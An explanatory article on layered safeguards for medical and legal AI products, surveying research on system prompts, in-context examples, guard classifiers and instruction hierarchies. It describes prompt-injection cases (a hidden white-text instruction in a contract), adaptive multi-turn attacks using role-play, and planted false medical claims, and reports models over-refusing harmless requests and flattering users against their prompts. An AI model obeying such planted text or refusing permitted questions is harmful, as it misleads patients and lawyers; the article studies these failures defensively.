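# Layered safeguards for AI products in medicine and law: prompts, examples, classifiers and training

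## What the layers are and how an AI product fails

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop these models, and many other companies build products on them. The model behind a pharmacy's chat service may be the same one that writes poems and debugs code elsewhere, so a company that wants a narrow and careful product has to restrict the model with safeguards. A *layer* is one safeguard in a product that can prevent or stop a bad output. A product team can put layers in the prompt (the text that goes into the model), as instructions or worked examples. It can also run checks outside the model. Training can build behaviour into the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds.

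Two invented products serve as examples. A pharmacy chain runs a medicines service that answers patients' typed questions about their prescriptions, using the official leaflets and the patient's own medication record. It is not supposed to diagnose or change a dose. A law firm runs a legal research assistant that finds relevant cases and statutes and drafts a short memo with citations. The lawyer reading the memo is trained to check it, but the patient usually has no way to check the answer and may act on it within minutes.

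### The path of a request

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks the medicines service whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Taking the two together raises the risk of bleeding. The model receives much more than the one line the patient types.

The *system prompt*, at the top, contains the product team's standing instructions for every conversation. Here it limits the service to questions about the patient's medicines, requires a warning about any known interaction, and forbids advice to change a prescription. Below it the team may add *in-context examples*, which are sample requests with desired answers for the model to imitate. A search program then finds the relevant passages in the ibuprofen leaflet and the patient's record and pastes them in. The model receives all of this as one long text, with markers showing where each part begins.

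Many products also screen the question before it reaches the model. They often use a *guard classifier*, a separate trained model that labels a request or an answer as allowed or not allowed. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the sequence industry has converged on: moderating the input, routing the request to a mode that suits its risk, constraining the form of the output, and monitoring the result.

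Then the model writes a draft. Whatever the prompt contains, the draft also reflects *trained behaviour*, a tendency that training has put into the model's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, the main training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. A product team can sometimes add *fine-tuning*, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data.

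The draft can go through its own guard classifier. It can also go through a *fixed check*, which is ordinary code that tests text against a rule or a trusted record without a language model. For the warfarin patient, the code might look up both drugs in a table of interactions and hold back any answer that lacks the bleeding warning. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a paper about AI agents, calls these two kinds of check "neural" and "symbolic" guardrails. It argues that training makes unsafe actions less likely but cannot rule them out, because a language model's output is probabilistic. A symbolic guardrail can give a guarantee, but only for the specific class of requirement written into it.

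The last layer is a person. In the medicines service this is normally the patient, but the team can arrange for *escalation*, which means passing a case to a person (here a pharmacist) instead of answering or blocking it. In the law firm, a lawyer reads everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names two weaknesses of human review. People are comparatively slow, and they tend to rely on automated output without enough scrutiny, which researchers call automation bias.

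Different companies control different steps. Microsoft's advice to companies that build on language models groups the safeguards under four headings: the model, the safety system around it, the system prompt and retrieved documents, and the user's experience of the product. The model and the safety system typically belong to the platform and are much the same for every customer. The other two vary with the application. So the pharmacy chain writes its own system prompt and examples, picks the leaflets, programs the fixed checks and employs the pharmacists, while the model's developer decides the trained behaviour. A platform may supply a guard classifier, and a product team can add another. If the pharmacy chain dislikes some of the trained behaviour, it can fine-tune the model where the developer permits that. Otherwise it has to work around the problem with the layers it controls.

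### Seven failures

A product for patients or lawyers can go wrong in at least these ways.

1. *Answering outside the permitted scope.* A patient asks the medicines service whether a mole looks cancerous, and the service offers an opinion. The opinion may even be right, but nobody at the pharmacy chain has tested the service for that use.

2. *Leaving out required content.* The service explains how ibuprofen eases a sore knee and omits the bleeding risk. Every sentence in the answer is true.

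3. *Stating a false or invented fact.* The legal research assistant supports an argument with a case that no court ever decided, complete with a plausible name, year and page number.

4. *Judging badly in a case nobody foresaw.* A patient has missed a tablet that lowers blood sugar. The leaflet's advice is to take a missed dose on remembering it, and the service repeats that advice, although the patient has mentioned not eating for two days. The service has broken no rule, and the patient's blood sugar may now fall dangerously low.

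5. *Helping a user who means harm.* Someone asks which of an elderly relative's tablets would cause a death that looked natural. Few such users ask so plainly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

6. *Obeying planted text.* A lawyer asks the assistant to summarise a contract that the other side drafted. The contract contains a sentence, in white type on a white page, instructing any AI system to describe the indemnity clause as standard, and the summary duly does so. This is *prompt injection*: text from a user or a document that the model obeys as if it were an instruction from the product team.

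7. *Refusing a harmless request.* A patient asks for the largest safe daily dose of paracetamol. A guard classifier labels the question as a sign of self-harm, and the patient gets a helpline number and no dose. A harmless request that gets no useful answer is a *false refusal*.

Bad judgement is the hardest of these to test for, because someone has to decide what good judgement would have been. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of deciding whether to prescribe warfarin to a 75-year-old woman with high blood pressure, an irregular heartbeat, chronic kidney disease and a history of falls. Her irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke, which warfarin helps to prevent, but her kidney disease and falls raise the risk of internal bleeding. Even an experienced doctor needs time to assess a model's answer. An invented court case is much easier to catch, because a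 program can check whether the case exists.

False refusals tend to increase as a team reduces the other failures on the list. A layer's *miss rate* is the share of cases it should stop but lets through. A team can usually lower the miss rate by making the layer stricter, and could reach zero by refusing everyone, but a stricter layer turns away more patients with ordinary questions.

### Defence in depth

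No single layer deals with all seven failures. Engineers in other dangerous fields have long handled similar problems with *defence in depth*, which means using several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a typical combination for AI: a model with safety training, filters on its input and output, and monitoring of the content.

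The best-known picture of layered safeguards comes from the study of accidents. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, an article for doctors, compared the defences of a high-technology system to slices of Swiss cheese. Some slices are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, some are people, such as surgeons and pilots, and some are procedures. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let the hazard through.

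Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the patient or the system, as when the operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers built in, sometimes years earlier. In the medicines service, a tired pharmacist who approves an escalated answer without reading it commits an active failure. If the team loaded an out-of-date set of leaflets last spring, that is a latent condition. The model will draw on the old leaflet, and a fixed check that compares the answer with the same leaflet will not detect the error.

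Reason's distinction is useful because a team can look for latent conditions before anyone is harmed, whereas it is hard to predict what form the next slip will take.

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) reports that some practitioners believe they have several layers of safeguards when they have only one. It compares a language model on its own to a donut, with one large hole. Instructions in the prompt, which the paper calls "Pretty Please" prompts, do not close the hole, though further training may shrink it. On this view, a well-trained model with a careful system prompt is still a single layer, and layered protection requires separate components elsewhere in the application. That may be too harsh on prompts, which do change what a model writes, but the paper is right that an instruction and the model that should follow it can fail together.

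Stacking layers can help because a bad case has to get past all of them. Dung and Mai (2025) calculate in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that if ten layers each miss one bad case in ten, and a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely, all ten will miss the same case only once in ten billion. The share of bad cases that gets past every layer is the *joint miss rate*. How low it is in practice depends on the *failure correlation*, which measures how much two layers tend to miss the same cases, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

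The Swiss cheese model is a model of accidents, but some users of AI products try to make safeguards fail on purpose. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a study of how health professionals understand the metaphor, describes holes that open and close at random and hazards that get through by chance. An *adaptive attacker* studies a safeguard and changes their requests until one passes, rather than relying on chance. A stack of safeguards that almost never fails a patient with an honest question may still fail quickly against such an attacker.

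### The route to the model changes the layers

The safeguards on a model depend partly on how people reach it. Members of the public mostly use the developer's website or phone app. Product teams connect their software through an application programming interface, or API, which takes in text and returns the model's reply. Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* explains that the Claude apps start every conversation with a system prompt, partly to supply up-to-date information, and that updates to this prompt do not apply to the API. A pharmacy chain that builds on the API therefore gets Claude's trained behaviour without the public app's instructions, and has to write its own.

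This has led to disputes over what a test measured. In early 2024 about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and other experts put common voting questions to five models through developer interfaces and rated half of the answers inaccurate. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that Meta's Llama 2, for instance, produced the claim that Californians can vote by text message. The testers conceded, in an article that the Las Vegas Sun carried, that these interfaces do not always give the same answers as the web chatbots. Meta told Quartz that the study had "analyzed the wrong Meta product", since Llama 2 was a model for developers and the public would use something else.

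In the autumn of 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good ran a much larger test, collecting more than 150,000 answers from seven AI services to questions about the US midterm elections. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline, according to Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Microsoft's Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. False refusals were also common, especially in Spanish. Of the voting questions asked in Spanish, 32% got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

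Gardner does not specify whether the testers used the seven services through their public apps or their APIs. The difference could matter for Claude, at least, because a test through the API would run without the system prompt that Anthropic puts into its apps. The error rate could therefore apply either to the product that voters use or to a version without that prompt.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which compares chat interfaces with API endpoints, argues that tests through the API do not give enough insight into how chatbots behave with users. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. It cites earlier work in which identical prompts drew different responses from bare model calls and from real users' sessions, because the chatbots had adapted to those users. A model's published safety score is therefore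 a poor guide to the pharmacy chain's medicines service. The score does not cover the chain's system prompt, leaflets or fixed checks, so the chain has to test the finished service through the interface its patients use.

### What "regulated" adds

In medicine and law, a licensed person or firm must answer for what a chatbot invents, and a pharmacist or lawyer can lose the right to practise. If the legal research assistant invents a case and the lawyer includes it in a filing, the lawyer has to explain the error to the court, even though it may come from trained behaviour that neither the lawyer nor the firm could change.

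The accountable person needs records to give that explanation. For one answer from the medicines service, a useful record would include the patient's question, the version of the system prompt, the retrieved passages, the version of the model, the result of each check, the final answer and the name of anyone who reviewed it. Without the retrieved passages, for example, nobody could tell whether a wrong answer arose because the leaflet was out of date or because the model had not followed a current one. Records help to prevent errors as well as to assign blame. Reason argued that an organisation that does not analyse its mishaps and near misses in detail has no way to find the conditions that keep causing the same error.

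Regulated work also calls for validation of changes, which means testing a new version before it goes live to show that the product still does what it should. Which changes need validation, and who must approve them, differs between medicine and law. A product team can validate changes to its own prompt and code, but the model is harder because its developer may alter it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* points out that many updates happen silently, so a model can change even when its name stays the same. The pharmacy chain can partly protect itself by asking the developer for a version that will not change, and by rerunning all its test questions before moving to the next version.

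## Instructions in the prompt

The system prompt is the easiest layer to change. A product team can add a line such as "Do not advise patients to change a dose", and the model's next answer can reflect it, although each added line makes every request slightly more expensive. Instructions work because developers train models to follow instructions in their input. This training also makes the system prompt less than binding, because the user's messages are part of the same input.

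Ordinary software stores settings where users cannot change them. A language model has no such place, because it receives the system prompt, a patient's question and a leaflet as one stream of text. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines a model's context as a time-ordered sequence of messages and points out that no message is inherently an instruction or data. For example, an email fetched by a tool may be plain information in one conversation and a request to share a project's details in another.

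Markers separate the messages, but they have an effect only because the developer trained the model to treat text behind different markers differently. Developers fix these markers during training, so models learn fewer than five levels of priority, according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026). If the pharmacy chain invented its own level, say for its pharmacists, nobody could be sure that the model would apply it.

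### How models learn whose instructions come first

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the *instruction hierarchy*, a policy for resolving conflicts between instructions, and trained a model to follow it. The policy ranked the model provider's instructions first, then the user's, then any in text returned by tools such as search engines. OpenAI later added a level for developers between the provider and the user (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, *IH-Challenge*, 2026). On an OpenAI model, the pharmacy chain's instructions therefore rank below OpenAI's and above the patient's.

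Guo and colleagues state the policy precisely. Start with every possible response, and go through the roles from the highest priority to the lowest. At each role, keep only the responses that satisfy its instructions, unless that would leave none. If $B_{i-1}$ is the set of responses still allowed and $C_i$ is the set that satisfies role $i$, then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if this set is not empty} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

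The service follows a patient's request only if a response can satisfy both the request and the chain's rules. It will answer in Polish if asked, but it won't approve a double dose, because any approval would break those rules.

Training only makes responses that fit the policy more likely; the model does not run this calculation. In Guo and colleagues' method, each training task has a high-priority instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, an empty slot for a lower-priority message, and a short program that grades the response. An attacking model fills the slot with a message meant to make the model in training break the instruction, then tests and revises it. The model in training then answers several times, the program grades each answer, and training reinforces the answers that pass. A model could score well by refusing whenever a password comes up, so the researchers added harmless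 tasks on which a refusal counts as a failure.

This training raised the share of conflicts that GPT-5 Mini handled correctly from 84.1% to 94.1%, on average across 16 tests. It raised the share from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks to the model. Ordinary quality fell slightly, with the model's win rate in chat comparisons against o1, an older OpenAI model, dropping from 71% to 66%.

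Other developers' models vary widely in how reliably they follow the system prompt. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations for the security firm HiddenLayer. When a single user message conflicted with a rule in the system prompt, the models followed the rule 84.6% of the time on average. The rate was 98.3% for GPT 5.4, 93.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.4% for the open-weight Qwen 3 235B. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) attributes such failures to the model's internal processing, in which the user's request can outweigh the system prompt.

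The wording of the prompt made a large difference. On a matched set of direct requests to break a rule, average compliance with the rule was 78.3% when the prompt only stated it and 93.2% when the prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. When McCauley and colleagues then added an exact refusal for the model to recite, the average fell to 85.0%. To pass, the model now had to recite the refusal as well as follow the rule, so the drop doesn't show that models broke the rule more often. It suggests that a team should test each addition to a prompt, because a model can make more mistakes when it has more instructions to follow.

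### An agent compared with its own prompts

These tests check whether a model keeps to a clear rule when asked to break it. A real system prompt also contains instructions that no user challenges, such as "be warm" or "don't flatter", and the team may never notice if the model neglects them. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, examined how well one agent followed both kinds of instruction.

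In a randomised trial, young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers, either in conversation with an agent running on GPT-4o or by answering nearly identical questions in an online journal. The researchers ran the trial first with students and then with a national US sample. They rewrote the agent's system prompt in between, so they could compare the same model under two sets of instructions.

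The conversations contained 17,930 turns, of which the agent wrote 9,317 (2,382 in the first study and 6,935 in the second). Two people independently labelled 100 agent turns and 100 participant turns for features such as praise, advice and challenge. The researchers tested language models' labels against these human labels, then used the models to label every turn.

Nepal and colleagues distinguish *checkable rules*, which anyone can verify from the transcript, such as a length limit, from *dispositional rules*, which describe a manner, such as being gently challenging.

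| Instruction in the prompt | Kind of rule | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences (second study) | Checkable | Complied in 72% of 6,935 turns |
| Follow the scripted ending (second study) | Checkable | Complied in 98% of 457 sessions |
| Ask one question at a time (first study) | Checkable | Demanded two or more answers in 39% of 2,382 turns |
| Get at least 15 responses per session (first study) | Checkable | Complied in 7% of 230 sessions |
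| Do not "automatically validate everything the user says" (second study) | Dispositional | Praised or reassured in 51.7% of 6,935 turns |
| Ask "gently challenging" questions (second study) | Dispositional | Challenged in 1.2% of 6,935 turns |

The praise figure includes brief openers such as "Great". Without them, the agent still praised participants in roughly a third of its turns. The agent praised participants about half the time whether they were weighing options, describing a hard day or typing a few words.

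Nobody would want a challenge in every reply, but even one per session would have come to about 7% of turns, and 55% of participants finished all four sessions without receiving any. In the first study, whose prompt never mentioned challenge, the rate was 1.1%, so adding the instruction apparently changed nothing. The human coders agreed less about challenge than about any other label, but challenges were so rare that these disagreements hardly affect the conclusion.

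Nepal and colleagues' conclusion that the agent followed no rule about manner is slightly too strong. The agent praised participants in 84% of turns under the first prompt, which cautioned mildly against praise, and in 52% under the firmer wording. The firmer wording may have helped, although the participants had changed too. The agent did not follow every checkable rule either, as the results for question-stacking and session length show. Compliance with the limit on reply length also declined within a session, from 82% of early replies to 62% of those after the fifteenth turn.

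The script for each activity told the agent to get the participant to settle on something, such as a goal or a next step. The agent followed this instruction, and when participants hesitated, it almost always asked again. Participants who faced more of these demands reported more doubt about their plans at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their doubt at the start (standardised coefficient 0.25, 107 people). The link may not be causal, since undecided people get more demands and may also end up more doubtful. Still, an audit of compliance alone would have rated this behaviour a full success, although it was the only one associated with a worse outcome.

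The audit covers only one subject and one model, GPT-4o as it worked in 2025. A newer model might challenge people when asked to, and a team could check this by repeating the count on its own transcripts.

### Rewriting a vague rule

Nepal and colleagues recommend writing rules that a team can check, and then checking them. For example, they would replace "do not be overly agreeable" with a limit of one affirming clause per reply, and none in a reply that asks for a decision.

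The medicines service might have the line "Be cautious about interactions." Two pharmacists reading the same transcript could disagree about whether the model had obeyed it. A checkable version would be:

> If the patient asks about a medicine that the interaction table pairs with one mentioned in their record or messages, name both medicines and the risk in the first two sentences. Tell the patient to speak to a pharmacist before taking the new medicine.

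When a patient on warfarin asks about ibuprofen, the warfarin in the record triggers the rule. The answer passes if its first two sentences contain "warfarin", "ibuprofen" and "bleeding", and if it sends the patient to a pharmacist. Every week the team can run a short program that finds the conversations where the rule applied and counts the passes. If 388 out of 400 pass, someone has to read the twelve transcripts that failed. The program needs a list of brand names, because a patient may write Nurofen or Advil. It should also count warnings in conversations where the table lists no interaction, since a model that warned every patient about every drug would otherwise get a perfect score.

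The rule specifies the first two sentences because a warning placed later can be easy to miss. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), a study of how models handle patients' misconceptions, physicians examined ten responses in which GPT-5 had addressed a false assumption. In three, the correction took up 5% of the response or less, and the physicians found that the rest of the response often obscured such corrections. All three would have met a rule that only required a warning somewhere in the answer.

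Replacing a vague instruction with a precise rule can miss cases the vague one was meant to cover. For example, a patient on warfarin might mention black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, while asking when to take a vitamin. A cautious pharmacist would ask about the stools, but the new rule does not apply because there is no listed pair. The team can keep the vague instruction alongside the precise one, but should not count it as a safeguard until somebody has measured its effect.

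A checkable rule doesn't guarantee a better model either. Nepal and colleagues claim only that someone will notice when it fails. They doubt that rewording the prompt would be enough to make a model challenge the user, and suggest giving a second model the sole job of raising one counterpoint per session.

### Warnings about false information

An instruction can also tell the model to question its input. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 patient cases, each written to contain one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that does not exist. On average, the models elaborated on the invented detail 66% of the time under default settings and 44% of the time with a cautionary prompt, which Medical Economics (2025) describes as a single line reminding the model that the input could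 contain inaccuracies. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the prompt reduced the rate from 53% to 23%. Removing the randomness from the models' word choices brought no significant improvement.

Several of the same researchers repeated the test on the newer GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o had, but the rate fell to 7.67% with one mitigation prompt. A team that dropped the mitigation prompt when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would have made its product considerably less safe.

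False information can also concern real tests and treatments. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added one plausible false claim supporting a wrong answer to medical questions that models had answered correctly. Across 11 model configurations, 51.5% of the correct answers became incorrect. The rate was 69.5% when the claim appeared to come from an authority such as a clinical guideline. GPT-5.4, at medium reasoning, answered 81.3% of the original questions correctly, but the false claim overturned 36.1% of those correct answers. A model can recognise a made-up laboratory test by its unfamiliar name, but a false threshold for a real treatment looks like any other medical fact. A one-line warning may therefore help less against such claims than it did in the GPT-5 test.

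Adding true information seems to help. When Zhou and colleagues supplied a correct statement supporting the right answer and false statements supporting every wrong one, only 18.7% of the correct answers changed. This suggests that finding the right leaflet passage could help the medicines service protect a patient who has a mistaken belief.

### Long conversations and persistent users

Most of these experiments used short exchanges, but patients may return to the same conversation many times. In the career trial, the agent had already begun to exceed its length limit after fifteen turns.

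*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations: three sizes of Qwen3, three of Gemma 3, two of GPT-oss, Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. When the user set one rule at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three rules from the start, and by 63% when the user introduced the rules one at a time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best, but its accuracy still ended below 60% with three rules.

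These rules came from the user and concerned form and style, such as answering snarkily or avoiding pronouns. A rule about drug interactions in the system prompt might last longer, since developers train models to give system prompts more weight. Canaverde and colleagues also found that accuracy returned to its initial level whenever the user replaced an old rule with a new one, though it often fell faster after each replacement. Repeating a product's important rules every few turns may well work, but the experiment did not test repetition.

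Whether a model follows a company's rules depends much less on the length of the conversation than on how persistently the user tries to get around them. *PluralisticBehaviorSuite* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA project, generated 300 company policies across 30 industries. In legal services, for example, an assistant for the public might have to avoid giving legal advice, while one for lawyers could analyse a case freely. The study put each policy in the system prompt and tested 1,100 of their prohibitions in three ways. The first was a single prohibited request. The second was an ordinary conversation, with two to four permitted questions followed by one prohibited request. In the third, a team of AI agents planned an attack and adapted it to the model's replies for up to seven turns.

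| Model | No policy in prompt, one request | Policy in prompt, one request | Policy in prompt, ordinary conversation | Policy in prompt, persistent attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.3% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 74.4% |
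| Qwen3 8B | 17.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 84.4% |

Adding the policy to the prompt reduced GPT-4o's rate of clear violations from 9.6% to 0.2%. Asking a few harmless questions beforehand made little difference to most of the models. The results under attack look worse partly because attackers had five strategies for each prohibition and needed only one to succeed, but a real attacker can also try five times. Role-play and requests for a simulated document were among the most effective strategies.

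The labels in the last column are less reliable than the others. A language model judged the violations, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators on a small sample of GPT-4o's answers to attackers. Such errors could change the individual figures but could hardly account for a rise from 0.1% to 25.1%.

### What instructions catch and miss

Instructions are good at keeping ordinary users within a product's scope. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, models stuck to a list of permitted topics 97.1% of the time, even when the user asked for something else. But when the system prompt required certain details from a record and the user's request worked against including them, the models kept the details in only 68.7% of cases. A patient who asks the medicines service to skip the warnings is therefore more likely to succeed than one who asks it about an unrelated topic.

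Instructions do little for cases that nobody foresaw. The patient who missed a blood-sugar tablet and had not eaten for two days needs a model that recognises the danger, and a system prompt does not reliably supply that ability. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models eight types of system prompt and measured separately how well each model told unsafe requests from safe ones and how readily it refused. The prompts mainly changed how readily the models refused requests, including harmless ones. How well they told unsafe requests from safe ones depended far more on the model than on the prompt. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but the researchers tested each commercial model on only about 30 requests.

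Planted text is a further weakness. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* that it can lead commercial models to recommend dangerous treatments. A team can warn the model in the system prompt not to trust retrieved documents. In the tests by McCauley and colleagues, a detailed warning raised the average rate at which models ignored planted instructions from 63.4% to 76.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 ignored all of them with or without the warning, and Qwen 3 235B ignored about 5% either way. For a law firm whose assistant reads contracts drafted by the other side, the choice of model can matter far more than the wording of the warning.

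## Examples in the prompt

In-context examples show the model the behaviour a product team wants instead of describing it. Through *in-context learning*, the model infers a pattern from the examples and applies it to the next question without any change to its weights. The effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt, so the pharmacy chain has to send and pay for them with every request. Researchers call a prompt with examples "few-shot" and one without "zero-shot".

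### What examples convey

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format and tone. Two sample replies can show the medicines service how long an answer should be, where the warning goes and how to address a worried patient, which would take a page to describe.

Examples can also show where a category's boundary lies, which people often can't put into words. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) ran Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer, on 46 published tests in which a program has to sort, rate or rank texts. They gave it only the written definitions from the original papers. Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 tests. On 18 of the other 34, the researchers attributed the shortfall mainly to a labelling convention that the label's name doesn't state. In one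 hate speech dataset, for instance, annotators had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that merely promoted hate groups. A handful of labelled posts would reveal this convention, which is hard to guess from the label.

### Four borderline questions

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to show the medicines service when to escalate. It puts these four examples in the prompt:

| Patient's question | Desired result |
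|---|---|
| Can I have a glass of wine while I'm taking amoxicillin? | Answer from the leaflet |
| I forgot this morning's amlodipine. Can I take it now, at 3 pm? | Answer from the leaflet |
| I'm on warfarin and my gums have started bleeding when I brush my teeth. Is that normal? | Escalate to a pharmacist |
| I'm on warfarin and I've been vomiting since yesterday. Do I still take tonight's tablet? | Escalate to a pharmacist |

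The team wants the model to answer general questions about taking a medicine and to escalate when the patient reports a new symptom. The model could infer this rule from the examples. It would then escalate a question from a patient who takes metformin, a diabetes drug, and has been vomiting, even though no example mentions metformin.

But the rule "escalate every question about warfarin" fits the examples equally well. A model that inferred this rule would give the metformin patient the leaflet's routine advice. It would also make a patient wait for a pharmacist to learn whether to take warfarin in the morning or the evening. The two escalated questions are also the longest and come last, so a model could learn to escalate based on length or position.

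The team can rule out warfarin as the reason for a referral by using each medicine in two examples. One warfarin patient asks what time of day to take the tablet and gets an answer, while another has been vomiting and is referred to a pharmacist. Similarly, an amlodipine patient who has forgotten a tablet gets an answer, while one who has felt faint all day is referred. The medicine no longer predicts the result, so the symptom is the more obvious explanation.

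Even the better set of examples leaves some cases unclear, such as a patient who missed a blood-sugar tablet and has not eaten for two days, because going without food is not exactly a symptom. A written rule next to the examples, such as "escalate if anything the patient mentions could make the usual advice unsafe", would help.

### Number, order, balance and similarity

Adding examples to a prompt does not always improve performance. Anthropic's *multishot prompting*, an older guide, recommends three to five examples and says that more lead to better performance. But in *LogiNumSynth* (2025), a test of hard reasoning problems, going from zero to five examples had no consistent effect on six models. A team therefore has to try different numbers of examples on its own test questions.

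The order of the examples also matters. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which reordering the same examples substantially changed models' predictions. The pharmacy chain can easily check for this by shuffling its examples and rerunning its tests. If the model escalates a borderline question under one order and answers it under another, it has not learned from the examples which borderline questions to escalate.

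The mix of outcomes in a prompt's examples can push a model towards one answer. Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, had 11 open models read Spanish-language notes from a Colombian psychiatric hospital and say whether each note mentioned a given symptom. The few-shot prompts contained up to five phrases that expressed the symptom, and none that didn't. With these examples, the model Mistral-nemo found 88% of the true mentions on average, up from 53%, but the share of its "yes" answers that were correct fell from 49% to 26%, apparently because it answered "yes" too readily. However, most of the other models became more precise, and the researchers did not test a balanced set, so the one-sided examples may not fully explain the change. In the medicines service, too many examples of escalation could lead the model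 to send pharmacists too many routine questions, while too few could mean that it doesn't escalate dangerous ones.

Instead of using the same examples every time, a team can keep a library of several hundred questions that pharmacists have reviewed and have a search program insert the ones most similar to each new request. Unlike retrieved leaflets, which supply facts, these examples show the model how to handle a question. Šuppa and Kopčan built a program that searched for the best prompt for each task. One of its options was to show the model eight similar examples, balanced across the possible labels, and in one run it selected prompts of this kind for 6 of 13 tasks.

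Choosing examples by similarity alone is risky. In *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (2025), randomly chosen examples did at least as well as the most similar ones on all seven reasoning datasets. Very similar examples may all fall on the same side of a borderline. If the eight questions nearest to a new warfarin question all went to a pharmacist, the model would again treat warfarin itself as the reason for the referral. Balancing the retrieved examples by outcome guards against this.

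### How many examples an instruction is worth

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, measured instructions and examples on the same scale. Suppose a model sees an instruction and $n$ examples, and would need $n^*$ examples to do equally well without the instruction. The instruction is then worth

$$\mathrm{ESS}_n = n^* - n$$

examples, where ESS stands for effective sample size.

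They calculated this for an ideal predictor that must learn $d$ unknown numbers from noisy examples. The instruction supplies an estimate of those numbers with precision $c$, so a higher $c$ means a more specific instruction. If the predictor knows little beforehand and the instruction certainly concerns the right task, the instruction is worth about $c + d + 1$ examples before the predictor has seen any. If the instruction concerns the right task only with probability $p$, it cannot be worth much more than $p^2 d$ examples, however specific it is.

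With five unknown numbers and a precision of 100, an instruction that was certain to be about the right task was worth about 106 examples. A 10% chance that it was about the wrong task reduced its worth to 4.7 examples, because the predictor had no evidence of whether it applied. After 100 examples provided that evidence, the uncertain instruction's worth rose to 83.5.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an instruction that may be wrong should come with examples. But outdated examples can undermine a safety rule. If the pharmacy chain tightens its written escalation rule without updating the examples, a model that weighs the two sensibly may treat the new rule as the mistake. The team should change both together.

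### Examples compared with fine-tuning

A team with sample questions and answers could put them in the prompt or use them to fine-tune the model. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on the same data, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

One dataset described two groups of invented celebrities. For the first group, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". For the second group, the data included both orders, in separate examples. In the test, the model had to name celebrities in the first group from their descriptions. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model was right almost every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, because it tended to give names it had been trained to produce, whatever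 the question. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on the sentence "warfarin interacts with ibuprofen" might not mention warfarin when a patient asks what interacts with ibuprofen.

The prompt's advantage was smaller when the researchers used nonsense words, and it nearly vanished on questions about a category for which the data gave only one fact. Fine-tuning did as well as the prompt, and sometimes better, when a model first wrote out the reversals and other consequences of the data and the researchers added them to the training set. The researchers tested only one family of models and no reasoning models.

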